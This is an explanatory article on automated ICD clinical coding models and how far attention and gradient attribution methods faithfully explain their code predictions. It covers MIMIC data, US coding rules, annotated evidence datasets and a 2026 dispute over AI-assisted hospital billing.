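# Explaining automated clinical coding models: what evidence they use and how far attribution methods can be trusted

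## Clinical coding models and what it means to explain a code

Clinical coding turns a patient's medical record into standard codes. Most hospitals use codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains and individual countries adapt. In the American version, for instance, I48.91 stands for unspecified atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder whose type the record does not state. Automated clinical coding gives part of this work to a machine-learning model, which proposes codes based on the text of the record, usually the discharge summary that a hospital writes at the end of a stay. Explaining a proposed code means showing what in that text led the model to it, most often by highlighting a few words.

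Clinical coders are trained staff who read the documents from a patient's stay, work out what happened and pick the most accurate codes by hand, under rules that change regularly. Dong, Falis and colleagues (2022) report in *Automated clinical coding* that a coder in the Scottish health service handles about 60 cases a day, or seven to eight minutes each, and that departments can still have backlogs of several months. The codes are used mainly for billing in the United States, while other countries use them for national statistics, health planning and epidemiology. The American catalogue, ICD-10-CM, has around 68,000 diagnosis codes. Coders make mistakes with it and with related catalogues, and Dong and colleagues cite an average accuracy of about 83% for the UK, with individual studies ranging from 50% to 98%.

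A model that proposes codes saves the coder from searching the catalogue. The coder still has to find the passage in the record that supports each code, as *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) points out, and this is slow when the record is long and has many codes. Discharge summaries in the most studied dataset average about 1,500 words and 16 codes. At the Scottish pace, that leaves under half a minute per code, including reading time, though this is only a rough estimate because it combines figures from two countries. A reviewer who isn't shown the supporting text can either accept the code on trust or repeat the coding.

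A small invented discharge summary shows the problem. Real ones are some twenty times longer.

> Past medical history: atrial fibrillation. No hypertension, diabetes or previous stroke.
>
> Presentation: 58-year-old man with three days of fever and productive cough.
>
> Hospital course: Chest X-ray showed right lower lobe pneumonia. Intravenous ceftriaxone for three days, with good response. Atrial fibrillation monitored on telemetry, rate 80 to 90, no change in treatment.
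>
> Discharge medications: amiodarone 200 mg once daily; amoxicillin-clavulanate for four more days.

Suppose a model gives I48.91 a probability of 0.90 for this text. The two mentions of atrial fibrillation could have led to that prediction, and so could the mention of amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug. The reviewer can't tell from the code and its probability which evidence the model used.

### From text to code

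Researchers usually treat coding as multi-label classification, where the model makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each code in a list. It can therefore assign any number of codes, whereas an ordinary classifier picks only one. For a list of $L$ codes, the output is a row of $L$ zeros and ones.

The evidence for different codes sits in different places in a document. A model that reduced the document to a single vector (a list of numbers) would have to use that vector for thousands of decisions at once. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem with a model called CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification). CAML uses label-wise attention, which gives each code its own set of weights over the document and therefore its own summary of it.

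The model starts by turning each token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) into a vector. An encoder then mixes each vector with those around it, so that the vector $h_n$ at position $n$ carries something of its context. For every code $\ell$ the model also holds a learned vector $u_\ell$. The inner product $u_\ell^\top h_n$ scores how relevant position $n$ is to code $\ell$, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one over the $N$ tokens of the document:

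$$\alpha_{\ell,n} = \frac{\exp(u_\ell^\top h_n)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(u_\ell^\top h_m)}$$

Suppose that in the invented summary, each mention of "fibrillation" scores 6 for I48.91, "amiodarone" scores 5, and the other 80 or so tokens score 0. The weights are then 0.39 for each mention of "fibrillation", 0.14 for "amiodarone" and 0.08 for all the other tokens combined.

With these weights the model adds up the token vectors, which gives one vector for the document as it bears on this code:

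$$v_\ell = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_{\ell,n}\, h_n$$

A second learned vector $\beta_\ell$ and a constant $b_\ell$ turn that into a number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the number into a probability:

$$p_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell^\top v_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the example, suppose $\beta_\ell^\top h_n$ is 3 at each "fibrillation", 2 at "amiodarone" and 0 elsewhere, and $b_\ell = -0.43$. The weighted sum is about 2.6. Adding $b_\ell$ gives 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. The model proposes the code if $p_\ell$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which researchers typically choose by trying values on held-out data.

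The model is trained on documents and the codes that the hospital assigned to them. An algorithm adjusts all the learned vectors so that the predicted probabilities better match those codes. The training data doesn't show which words justified a code, because the hospital never recorded that. Training therefore sets the attention weights to whatever values help predict the codes. These weights are easy to display as highlighted text, and Mullenbach and colleagues offered them as explanations, though later work has disputed how far they count as such.

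PLM-ICD (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) has the same structure as CAML but a different encoder. CAML's encoder is a convolution that slides along the text and combines ten neighbouring words at a time. PLM-ICD uses a transformer, a network in which every token can draw on every other, and this one was pretrained on biomedical articles and clinical notes before being trained to assign codes. Such transformers can only take a limited length of text, commonly 512 tokens, so PLM-ICD cuts each summary into segments of 128 tokens, encodes them separately and joins the results before the attention step. It also uses a slightly richer way of scoring positions from an earlier model, LAAT, which replaces $u_\ell^\top h_n$ with $w_\ell^\top \tanh(V h_n)$, where $w_\ell$ is the code's own vector, $V$ is a matrix shared by all codes, and tanh squashes each number to between −1 and 1.

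The change of encoder affects how the weights can be interpreted. A large weight in CAML points to a ten-word snippet. In PLM-ICD it points to one token, whose vector may hold information from anywhere in the surrounding 128 tokens, so a large weight on a comma could in principle reflect a diagnosis half a paragraph away.

### The MIMIC records and how well models code

Nearly all of this research uses records from one American hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers can obtain these records as the MIMIC datasets under a data-use agreement. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012 and uses the ninth revision of the ICD. MIMIC-IV is larger, and part of it uses ICD-10 codes. In *Beyond ICD Codes*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 52,723 discharge summaries with 8,929 distinct codes in MIMIC-III, and 122,304 summaries with 16,155 codes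 in the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV. Dong and colleagues warn that models trained on MIMIC-III may not generalise to hospitals where notes are written differently, and the UK has no universal format for discharge summaries.

The codes in these records are an imperfect reference standard. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, found that the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III were under-coded by up to 35%, meaning that the summaries supported these codes more often than the hospital assigned them.

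Studies still score models against the hospital's codes. Precision is the share of proposed codes that the hospital also assigned, recall is the share of the hospital's codes that the model proposed, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Micro-F1 pools all decisions, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual codes, so a code that appears a dozen times counts as much as one that appears in thousands of records. Mullenbach and colleagues illustrate the gap with a hypothetical system that is perfect on the 500 most common codes in MIMIC-III and ignores all the others. It would have a micro-F1 of 84.2% and a macro-F1 of 5.2%.

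Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, ran the older classifiers and some newer language models on the same splits of the data. The language models, based on the open model Qwen3-4B, write out a list of codes instead of scoring every entry. These are their results for the full code lists, in percent:

| Model | MIMIC-III micro-F1 | MIMIC-III macro-F1 | MIMIC-IV micro-F1 | MIMIC-IV macro-F1 |
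|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 50.9 | 18.0 | 54.6 | 15.1 |
| PLM-ICD | 59.7 | 28.3 | 59.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, best prompt | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for coding | 56.6 | 20.0 | 58.7 | 21.2 |

PLM-ICD still leads here, four years after its publication. *Code Like Humans* (2025) also called it the state of the art. Cheng and colleagues have since trained Qwen3-4B to reach a micro-F1 of 57.7 on MIMIC-III and 59.5 on MIMIC-IV. Their scores are not strictly comparable with Wang and colleagues' because they kept the rare codes that Wang and colleagues' splits leave out. The language models in both studies have at most about four billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently.

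Most of PLM-ICD's lead over CAML seems to come from the encoder. On an older split of MIMIC-III, Huang and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 59.8 for PLM-ICD and 53.9 for CAML. Replacing PLM-ICD's attention with CAML's simpler version lowered the score only to 58.1, while removing label-wise attention lowered it to 48.0. The separate weights for each code therefore improve prediction, whether or not they are good explanations.

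PLM-ICD's precision of 62.4% and recall of 57.0% on MIMIC-IV are probably more useful to a reviewer than its combined score of 59.6. About 38 of every 100 codes the model proposes are not among those the hospital assigned, and it misses 43 of every 100 that the hospital did assign. Given what Searle and colleagues found, some of those 38 may be right, but a reviewer can tell which only by checking the text of the record.

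The replication study *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023) found that every model it tested struggled with rare codes, while document length hardly mattered. *Code Like Humans* reports that the F1 for a single code rises with the number of training examples until there are roughly 100, then levels off, so a code for a condition as common as atrial fibrillation is close to the best case. Dong and colleagues note that around 5,000 codes in MIMIC-III have fewer than ten examples. Some papers avoid the difficulty by testing only on the 50 most common codes. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) calls this an oversimplification, since coders use thousands.

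### What moved the model, what convinces a reader, what justifies the code

Suppose a tool highlights some words in the summary as the explanation for I48.91. Faithfulness is whether those words are the ones that led the model to predict the code. Plausibility is whether they convince a clinician or a coder. Studies of coding models mostly assess only these two properties, but a reviewer also needs soundness, which is whether the evidence the model used justifies the code under the coding rules and medical knowledge. An explanation can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

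Suppose a model has learned to rely on drug names. It gives the atrial fibrillation code a score of 0.90 on the invented summary, mostly because of amiodarone, and still gives 0.86 when both mentions of atrial fibrillation are deleted. If the tool highlights those two mentions anyway, any coder will find the explanation plausible, because they state the diagnosis outright, but it is not faithful, because the model relied mostly on the drug name. This does no harm to this patient, but a reviewer who has come to trust the model may accept the same code for a patient who takes amiodarone for a different rhythm disorder. Edin and colleagues see this as a risk to patients. They argue that research should prioritize faithfulness, because when a model relies on irrelevant features, an explanation can only look plausible by ignoring what the model did.

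If the tool highlights "amiodarone" instead, the explanation is faithful to the same model, and a clinician who knows the drug might well accept it. But the drug is not sound evidence for the code, even though the code is right for this patient. Doctors also prescribe amiodarone for rhythm disorders of the lower chambers of the heart, and coding rules broadly require a diagnosis that a clinician has written down, not just a drug on a list.

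Sound evidence can also score poorly on plausibility, at least as studies tend to measure it. Suppose a model relies on the second mention, the line about telemetry. That line supports the code well because it names the condition and records that staff monitored it during the stay. But studies usually measure plausibility by overlap with the evidence spans that human annotators marked, and Edin and colleagues observe that in the dataset they used, the annotators may have marked only the first of several mentions. If so, the telemetry line scores zero. That score arguably reflects a flaw in the measure rather than in the explanation, but it still counts towards the published average.

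How much each property matters depends on what the explanation is for. For a coder who only wants to check I48.91 for one patient, an explanation that points to "atrial fibrillation" is useful even if the model based its prediction on something else, because the coder can read the words and judge. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model for the next ten thousand patients needs to know what its predictions are based on.

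### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Plausibility needs human judgement. For faithfulness, researchers can experiment on the model itself, and the two commonest measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models in general. Both run the model again on an altered text. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the code given the full document $x$, and $r$ for the highlighted part. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the highlighted text is gone:

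$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted text is left:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

The first model gives a probability of 0.90 on the full summary. If the tool highlights both mentions of atrial fibrillation, removing them lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Keeping only those mentions gives 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Researchers take high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency as signs of a faithful explanation, so this one looks good. (Despite the name, a low sufficiency score means that the highlighted text is nearly sufficient.) The remaining 0.35 is presumably due in part to amiodarone, which was not removed. For the model that relies on drug names, the same highlighting would have a comprehensiveness of only 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. Either measure can be negative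 if the model becomes more confident on the altered text.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness need to be read together. If the tool highlighted only the first mention, that phrase alone might keep the probability high and give a good sufficiency score, while comprehensiveness stayed low because the model could still use the second mention. A tool that highlighted the entire summary would get a perfect sufficiency score of zero and a very high comprehensiveness score but would help nobody, so the amount of highlighted text has to be limited. When a method scores every token instead of marking a specific passage, DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many top-scoring tokens as human annotators marked on average, or repeat the measurement with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They offered the two measures as a starting point and left open how best to measure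 faithfulness.

Papers on coding models use "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" for somewhat different quantities. Edin and colleagues divide each fall in a code's probability by the original probability, so if that was 0.90, a fall of 0.55 becomes 0.61 and a fall of 0.10 becomes 0.11. They count any rise as zero and average over a run of 100 maskings. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the fall in the model's overall precision on its top few codes when either the highlighted text or everything else is removed. A comprehensiveness of 0.6 in one paper may therefore not be comparable to 0.6 in another.

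## What counts as sound evidence for a code

To judge whether a model had good grounds for I48.91, a reviewer needs a standard that doesn't depend on the model. For American records, the natural standard is the rule book that human coders use, the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). Two federal agencies publish the guidelines: the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and CMS, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. The current edition took effect on 1 October 2026, and HIPAA, a federal health-data law, requires coders to follow it.

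### What the coding rules accept

Under section I.A.19, the central rule on evidence, a coder assigns a diagnosis code because the provider has stated that the patient has the condition. The provider is the physician or other practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis. Their statement is enough, and coders don't check it against the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If the treating doctor writes "atrial fibrillation", the coder can assign the code without seeing an electrocardiogram. When parts of the record conflict, the coder asks the provider about the conflict, which coders call a query.

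The same rule stops coders from making diagnoses themselves. A coder who finds amiodarone on the medication list but no mention of a rhythm disorder can query the doctor but can't assign I48.91 (unspecified atrial fibrillation). CMS and NCHS let notes by other clinicians support a short list of items, including body mass index, the stage of a pressure ulcer and blood alcohol level. The related diagnosis still has to come from the provider, so a dietitian's note can establish a patient's body mass index but not a diagnosis of obesity.

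For some codes, no single phrase contains all the evidence. Unspecified codes such as I48.91 are for records that lack the detail for a more specific one. If the doctor had written "paroxysmal" anywhere in the summary, the right code would be I48.0. Part of the justification for I48.91 is therefore the absence of certain words, which highlighting can't show. Other codes combine two conditions. When the classification links conditions by the word "with", as it does for type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, coders treat them as related unless the record clearly states otherwise or another guideline requires a documented link. The evidence in the text is then two separate mentions, perhaps pages apart, and the link between them comes from the coding rules.

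Text that exactly matches a code can also be poor evidence for it. Coders don't normally give separate codes to symptoms that routinely accompany a disease they are already coding. In the invented summary, a model could propose a code for fever and highlight the word "fever", but the code would still be wrong because the fever is a symptom of the pneumonia.

All of this is American practice. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) notes that coders elsewhere follow country-specific rule books. England and Australia each publish their own standards. One thing to check before using a standard in another country is how uncertain diagnoses are coded, since this varies even within the United States. An American hospital codes an inpatient's "probable pneumonia" at discharge as if it were established, but an outpatient clinic does not. HIV is coded only when the diagnosis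 is confirmed, even for inpatients.

### Whether the patient had the condition

Clinical validation means checking whether the findings, test results and treatment in the record support the diagnosis the doctor wrote down, and it usually requires a clinician. Suppose a doctor writes "pneumonia" for a patient with a clear chest X-ray, no fever and a normal white cell count, and stops the antibiotics after a day. The code satisfies section I.A.19 because the provider has stated the diagnosis, but a clinical reviewer might well reject it. A patient may also plainly have a condition that no doctor named, in which case the coder cannot code it until someone answers a query.

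Soundness involves both checks, and the clinical one is harder for a model that reads only the discharge summary. The summary will often contain the diagnostic statement but may leave out the laboratory series or the X-ray report that a clinical reviewer would want. An explanation drawn from it can therefore meet the coding rule and leave the clinical question open. In the trade publication HealthLeaders, Gale urges hospital finance managers to make sure that new AI coding tools tie coded severity to objective clinical indicators.

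### Stated diagnoses, indirect signs and artefacts

With those rules in hand, a reviewer can sort highlighted text by how it bears on the code. A stated diagnosis names the condition, in full or by a recognised abbreviation, and attributes it to this patient. An indirect sign, such as a drug, a laboratory value or a symptom, makes the condition more likely without naming it. An artefact is text that happens to accompany the code in the training data but carries no information about the patient's health, such as a template heading. The invented summary has examples of each:

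| Highlighted text | Proposed code | Kind of evidence | Does it justify the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atrial fibrillation monitored on telemetry" | I48.91 | Stated diagnosis | Yes, and it shows that the condition needed attention during the stay |
| "atrial fibrillation" under past medical history | I48.91 | Stated diagnosis | Yes, but less firmly, because a history can include conditions that have resolved |
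| "amiodarone" | I48.91 | Indirect sign | No, but it is a reason to look for a stated diagnosis |
| "right lower lobe pneumonia" | J18.9 (pneumonia, unspecified organism) | Stated diagnosis | Yes |
| "ceftriaxone" | J18.9 | Indirect sign | No, because the drug treats many infections |
| "hypertension" | I10 (high blood pressure) | None, because the doctor ruled it out | No |
| "Discharge medications:" | Any | Artefact | No |

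The hypertension row is the easiest to get wrong. Beckh and colleagues found only eight different wordings, among them "hypertension" and "HTN", in 133 passages that human coders had marked as evidence for I10. Someone who checked the highlighted word against a list of accepted wordings would accept it and miss the "No" at the start of the sentence.

How evidence is sorted depends on the code as well as the words. Amiodarone is an indirect sign of atrial fibrillation, but for a code that records long-term use of a medicine, the medication list is close to a direct statement. The line between indirect signs and artefacts is also not always sharp. Atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age, so the phrase "58-year-old man" could slightly improve a model's predictions. The phrase probably belongs with the indirect signs because it is medically relevant, if only weakly, although no coder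 could cite it.

### The 2026 dispute over AI-assisted billing

In September 2026, coding from indirect signs became a public dispute about money. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 31 American health insurers, estimated that billing for more complex inpatient care had cost its companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reported that $653 million of this came from secondary conditions, meaning diagnoses other than the main reason for treatment. The association said hospitals were using AI to find these conditions, by scanning existing records or through software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes.

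Secondary diagnoses can raise what American hospitals are paid. Insurers mostly pay a set amount per admission according to its diagnosis-related group, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* explains that secondary diagnoses on the claim can move an admission into a better-paid tier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association's September analysis warned that these diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for software to detect. One of its examples was anaemia after major bowel surgery. Among patients who had this surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses were not accompanied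 by more blood transfusions. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at the association, told Niasse that if patients were truly sicker, the insurers would expect to see more treatment.

The American Hospital Association, one of the four bodies that approve the coding guidelines, rejected the analysis because it "lacks the context needed to meaningfully assess" the tools' effects, according to Bot Mutiny. In August, the association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) had already attributed the growth in more specific and more severe diagnoses partly to transitions between coding systems. It also accused insurers of inflating diagnoses themselves, citing a federal advisory commission's figure of $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans, partly due to such coding. The companies that sell the tools similarly maintain that the software corrects years of under-documentation,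 as reported in LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

A similar exchange took place in March. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* put the possible nationwide cost of AI-enabled coding at about $2.3 billion, most of it for outpatients. An expert on the hospital side told HFMA (2026), a healthcare finance association, that the increase reflected more accurate documentation. Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged in Muoio (2026), *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, that there may be "an element of correct coding" in the rise, but she thought upcoding, or billing for more severe illness than the patient had, was the more likely explanation.

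Insurance claims can't show why anaemia codes rose, because a claim contains codes but not the notes behind them. Hospitals may be coding straight from a low haemoglobin value, which breaks section I.A.19. Doctors may be writing "anaemia" because software prompted them to, which satisfies the rule but leaves open whether the diagnosis is clinically valid. Or they may be recording real anaemia that they used to leave out. The flat transfusion rate doesn't distinguish these explanations well, since doctors don't transfuse most patients with mild anaemia. It is better evidence that the patients didn't incur the extra treatment costs that the higher payment is supposed to cover.

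Reading the charts would help more. hitdoc (2026), in *The Feed*, a health-technology newsletter, describes a Blue Cross Blue Shield audit of the hospitals that had adopted AI-assisted coding fastest. Their rate of coding anaemia from acute blood loss rose from roughly 4% to over 12% in under three years. At the hospital with the steepest rise, chart review found that fewer than one in five of the patients given this code met the diagnosis. This is a second-hand account of an extreme case, so the proportion can't be taken as typical, but it does show that the association's worry rests on more than statistical inference. A coding tool that displayed "haemoglobin 9.8" as its evidence would at least let a reviewer catch such a code before billing.

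### Evidence that people have marked

Sorting highlights by hand works for one summary, but to evaluate explanations in bulk, researchers need records in which people have already marked the evidence. Two such datasets are available for the MIMIC records. For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired four professional coders, two specialising in inpatient coding and two in professional-fee coding, which covers bills for individual clinicians' work. Medical professionals marked the evidence in RD-IV-10, which Li and colleagues built for their evaluation of coding rationales.

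| | MDACE, inpatient | MDACE, professional-fee | RD-IV-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 302 charts from MIMIC-III | 52 of the same charts | 150 summaries from MIMIC-IV |
| Evidence spans | 3,934 | 5,563 | 5,391 |
| Codes per chart or summary | 11.3 | 31.4 | 14.8 |
| Spans per code, roughly | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Tokens per span | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.4 |

The number of spans per code differs mainly because the annotators had different instructions. A working coder stops at the first adequate piece of evidence, even if equally good evidence follows. Cheng and colleagues let the inpatient team work this way and called the result *sufficient* evidence. They asked the professional-fee team to mark every passage that supports a code, which they called *complete* evidence. This took so much longer that the team finished only 52 charts. In the invented summary, a sufficient annotation for I48.91 could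 be either mention of atrial fibrillation, while a complete one would include both.

Edin and colleagues suspected that annotators had tended to mark the first mention. Beckh and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing the positions of the two teams' spans, and found that sufficient evidence doesn't come earlier in the documents than complete evidence. They also expected the sufficient spans to be a subset of the complete ones, but this held for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams had assigned to the same notes. Their comparison was strict, so a slightly longer or shorter span may have counted as a mismatch. Even so, the "complete" annotations can't serve as a full list of acceptable evidence.

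Some annotated spans aren't adequate evidence by themselves. One coder marked "in the distant past" as the evidence for a history of smoking, although the same sentence also described the smoking. Beckh and colleagues suggest that a link to a second span may have gone missing, or that the coder marked too little. If a model highlighted the word "smoked" there, its evidence would be better than the coder's, but it wouldn't count as correct when scored against the annotation.

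Before the main annotation work for MDACE, both coders in each team independently annotated the same three charts. Cheng and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The inpatient coders reached 0.53 and the professional-fee coders 0.24. They had often marked the same or similar evidence in different places. They also differed over symptoms and external causes of injury, which some coders leave out because billing doesn't depend on them, and one of the professional-fee coders lacked experience. After the coders reviewed each other's work and a supervisor decided what they couldn't resolve, alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Because these later figures were measured after the coders had settled their differences, the earlier ones are a better guide to what another coder working alone would mark, though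 three charts are very few.

The evidence annotations in RD-IV-10 are broader. Its annotators marked direct and indirect mentions, medications and other relevant clinical factors, in spans that range from single words to whole sentences. A reasonable highlight is therefore less likely to count as an error, but a match with RD-IV-10 doesn't establish that the evidence is sound under the American guidelines. If its annotators had worked on the invented summary, they might well have marked "amiodarone" as support for I48.91, and a model that relied on the drug name alone would then appear to have found good evidence.

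### Codes that the summary doesn't support

MDACE's coders worked through each chart from scratch, then looked again for any of the hospital's original codes they had missed. They still found evidence for only 2,370 (45%) of the 5,250 codes the hospital had assigned to the inpatient charts. They also added about three and a half codes per chart that the hospital hadn't assigned.

Part of the shortfall comes from missing documents. Coders may assign a procedure code only from a procedure or operative note, and over 37% of the stays had no operative note in the data. Cheng and colleagues attribute a third of the missing codes to this. Even with those codes excluded, the coders would have confirmed only about 55% of the rest. Coding guidelines had also changed since the hospital assigned its codes, but there is no record of how the hospital's coders reached their decisions, so nobody can tell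 how much of the shortfall that explains. The project may also have introduced some mismatches, because its coders used ICD-10 and software converted many of their codes to the ICD-9 codes used in MIMIC-III.

A model that reads only discharge summaries also misses some of the evidence, because the hospital coded from the whole chart. In MDACE, about 13% of the inpatient evidence is in other documents, mostly physicians' notes. Some of the codes it supports may have support in the summary as well, since the inpatient coders stopped once they had enough evidence. For professional-fee coding, over 70% of the evidence is outside the discharge summary.

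The gap is much smaller in RD-IV-10, which has evidence for 2,223 code assignments, compared with the 2,422 that the hospital made for the same summaries. This must be partly because the records are newer and the annotators used the same coding system as the hospital. The task probably matters too. Li and colleagues list the hospital codes for which their annotators could find no support, which suggests that the annotators started from each code and searched for support. Finding support for a given code is easier than arriving at the same code from a fresh reading of the chart, especially when a drug name can count as support.

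These gaps affect any judgment of a model's evidence. Suppose the hospital assigned I48.91 because of a cardiologist's note, and the discharge summary mentions only amiodarone. A model that reads the summary and proposes the code is scored as correct, although the summary contains no sound evidence for it. If this happens often in the training data, the model learns to predict the code from the drug name. A more cautious model that withheld the code because the summary didn't state the diagnosis would be scored as wrong.

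Changing the reference codes can lower a model's score even when the model and the kind of text it processes stay the same. The MDACE charts come from the standard MIMIC-III test set, yet Li and colleagues found that the precision of PLM-ICD's top eight codes falls from 78% against the hospital's codes to 55% against MDACE's. An evaluator should therefore check whether the summary supports a code before judging the highlight for it. If the summary does support the code, the evaluator can compare the highlight with the passages that state the diagnosis. Otherwise, even a perfectly faithful highlight can only show which unsound evidence the model used.

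## Scoring words with attention and gradients

To highlight the text behind the code I48.91 (unspecified atrial fibrillation), a tool needs to score every token in the summary for that code alone. Attention weights and gradients require the least computation because both come from the model's own calculations, whereas LIME, SHAP and occlusion alter the text and rerun the model many times. The choice of method matters because, on the same summary, one method can score the diagnosis highest and another can score a line break highest.

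### Attention weights

The simplest score for token $n$ is its attention weight $\alpha_{\ell,n}$. The model computes this weight when making its prediction, so the score requires no extra computation, and most research on explaining coding models has used it. Edin and colleagues found that earlier studies of these models had not compared attention with other established methods or measured its faithfulness.

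A token can have a large attention weight but little influence on the prediction. The weight sets how much of the vector $h_n$ goes into the document vector for the code, but the effect on the prediction also depends on what $h_n$ contains. In CAML, position $n$ adds $\alpha_{\ell,n}\,\beta_\ell^\top h_n$ to the score that is converted into a probability. In the invented summary, each "fibrillation" adds 0.39 × 3 = 1.17 and "amiodarone" adds 0.14 × 2 = 0.28. A line break with a weight of 0.50 would add nothing if its $\beta_\ell^\top h_n$ were zero.

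A bigger difficulty is that the encoder mixes information across tokens before the final attention layer. In PLM-ICD, the vector for a line break could encode that the patient has atrial fibrillation, which is stated elsewhere in the same segment. A large weight on the line break would then correctly describe what the last layer did, but the coder would see a highlighted blank. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) make the same point about their own tests, which cover only how well attention ranks "intermediate quantities" that earlier layers may already have changed.

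Attention rollout is meant to trace the weights back to the original tokens. For each encoder layer, it averages the attention weights over the attention heads and adds an identity matrix to represent the information that each position carries forward unchanged. It then multiplies the layers' matrices together and multiplies the result by the weights for the code. This follows the routes that information could have taken but ignores what the vectors contain.

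### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Write $x_n$ for the vector that represents token $n$ before the encoder has mixed anything into it, and $p_\ell$ for the probability of the code. The calculation runs backwards from $p_\ell$ through every layer to $x_n$, so the resulting score belongs to the original token even if the encoder moved its information elsewhere. Input times gradient multiplies the two vectors number by number (written $\odot$) and takes the length of the result:

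$$G_{\ell,n} = \left\lVert x_n \odot \frac{\partial p_\ell}{\partial x_n} \right\rVert_2$$

A length is never negative, so the score shows how strongly a word influences a code's probability but not whether the word raises or lowers it. In "No hypertension", the word "No" may well lower the probability of I10, the code for high blood pressure. It would then get a high score for I10, as would a word that raised the probability.

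Gradients can also understate the importance of repeated evidence. Suppose a toy model outputs $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when the first and second mentions of atrial fibrillation are present and 0 when they are absent. With both mentions present, the sum is 2, so a slight change to either input doesn't affect the output. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though the output depends entirely on these two mentions.

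Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the slope along a path. It starts from a baseline $b$ that carries no information, such as a row of mask tokens, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{\ell,n} = (x_n - b_n) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_\ell\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_n}\, dt$$

In the toy model, the sum reaches the cap halfway along the path, so the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and each mention gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output with both mentions and the output with neither. Integrated gradients always has this property, but Edin and colleagues again take the length of each token's vector, which loses both the sign and the exact sum. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at several points along the path, so the method takes several times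 as much computation as input times gradient.

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it makes the comparison inside each unit of the network. If a unit's input has moved from $u_0$ at the baseline to $u$, and its output from $v_0$ to $v$, DeepLIFT replaces the local slope with the ratio

$$m = \frac{v - v_0}{u - u_0}$$

and passes these ratios back through the layers to the tokens. In the toy model, the sum has risen by 2 and the output by 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and each mention again gets 0.5.

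### AttInGrad

When Edin and colleagues compared attention with input times gradient on discharge summaries, they saw that the two often picked different tokens and that their mistakes rarely coincided. They therefore multiplied the scores and called the product AttInGrad:

$$\mathrm{AttInGrad}_{\ell,n} = \alpha_{\ell,n} \left\lVert x_n \odot \frac{\partial p_\ell}{\partial x_n} \right\rVert_2$$

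Suppose a transformer model gives three tokens of the invented summary these scores for I48.91:

| Token | Attention | Input times gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| line break | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| "fibrillation" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| "amiodarone" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

Attention alone would highlight the line break. Input times gradient scores "fibrillation" highest and "amiodarone" not much lower. Multiplying the two methods' scores gives "fibrillation" eight times the score of "amiodarone" and twelve times that of the line break, so a tool that highlighted only the top token would show the coder the stated diagnosis.

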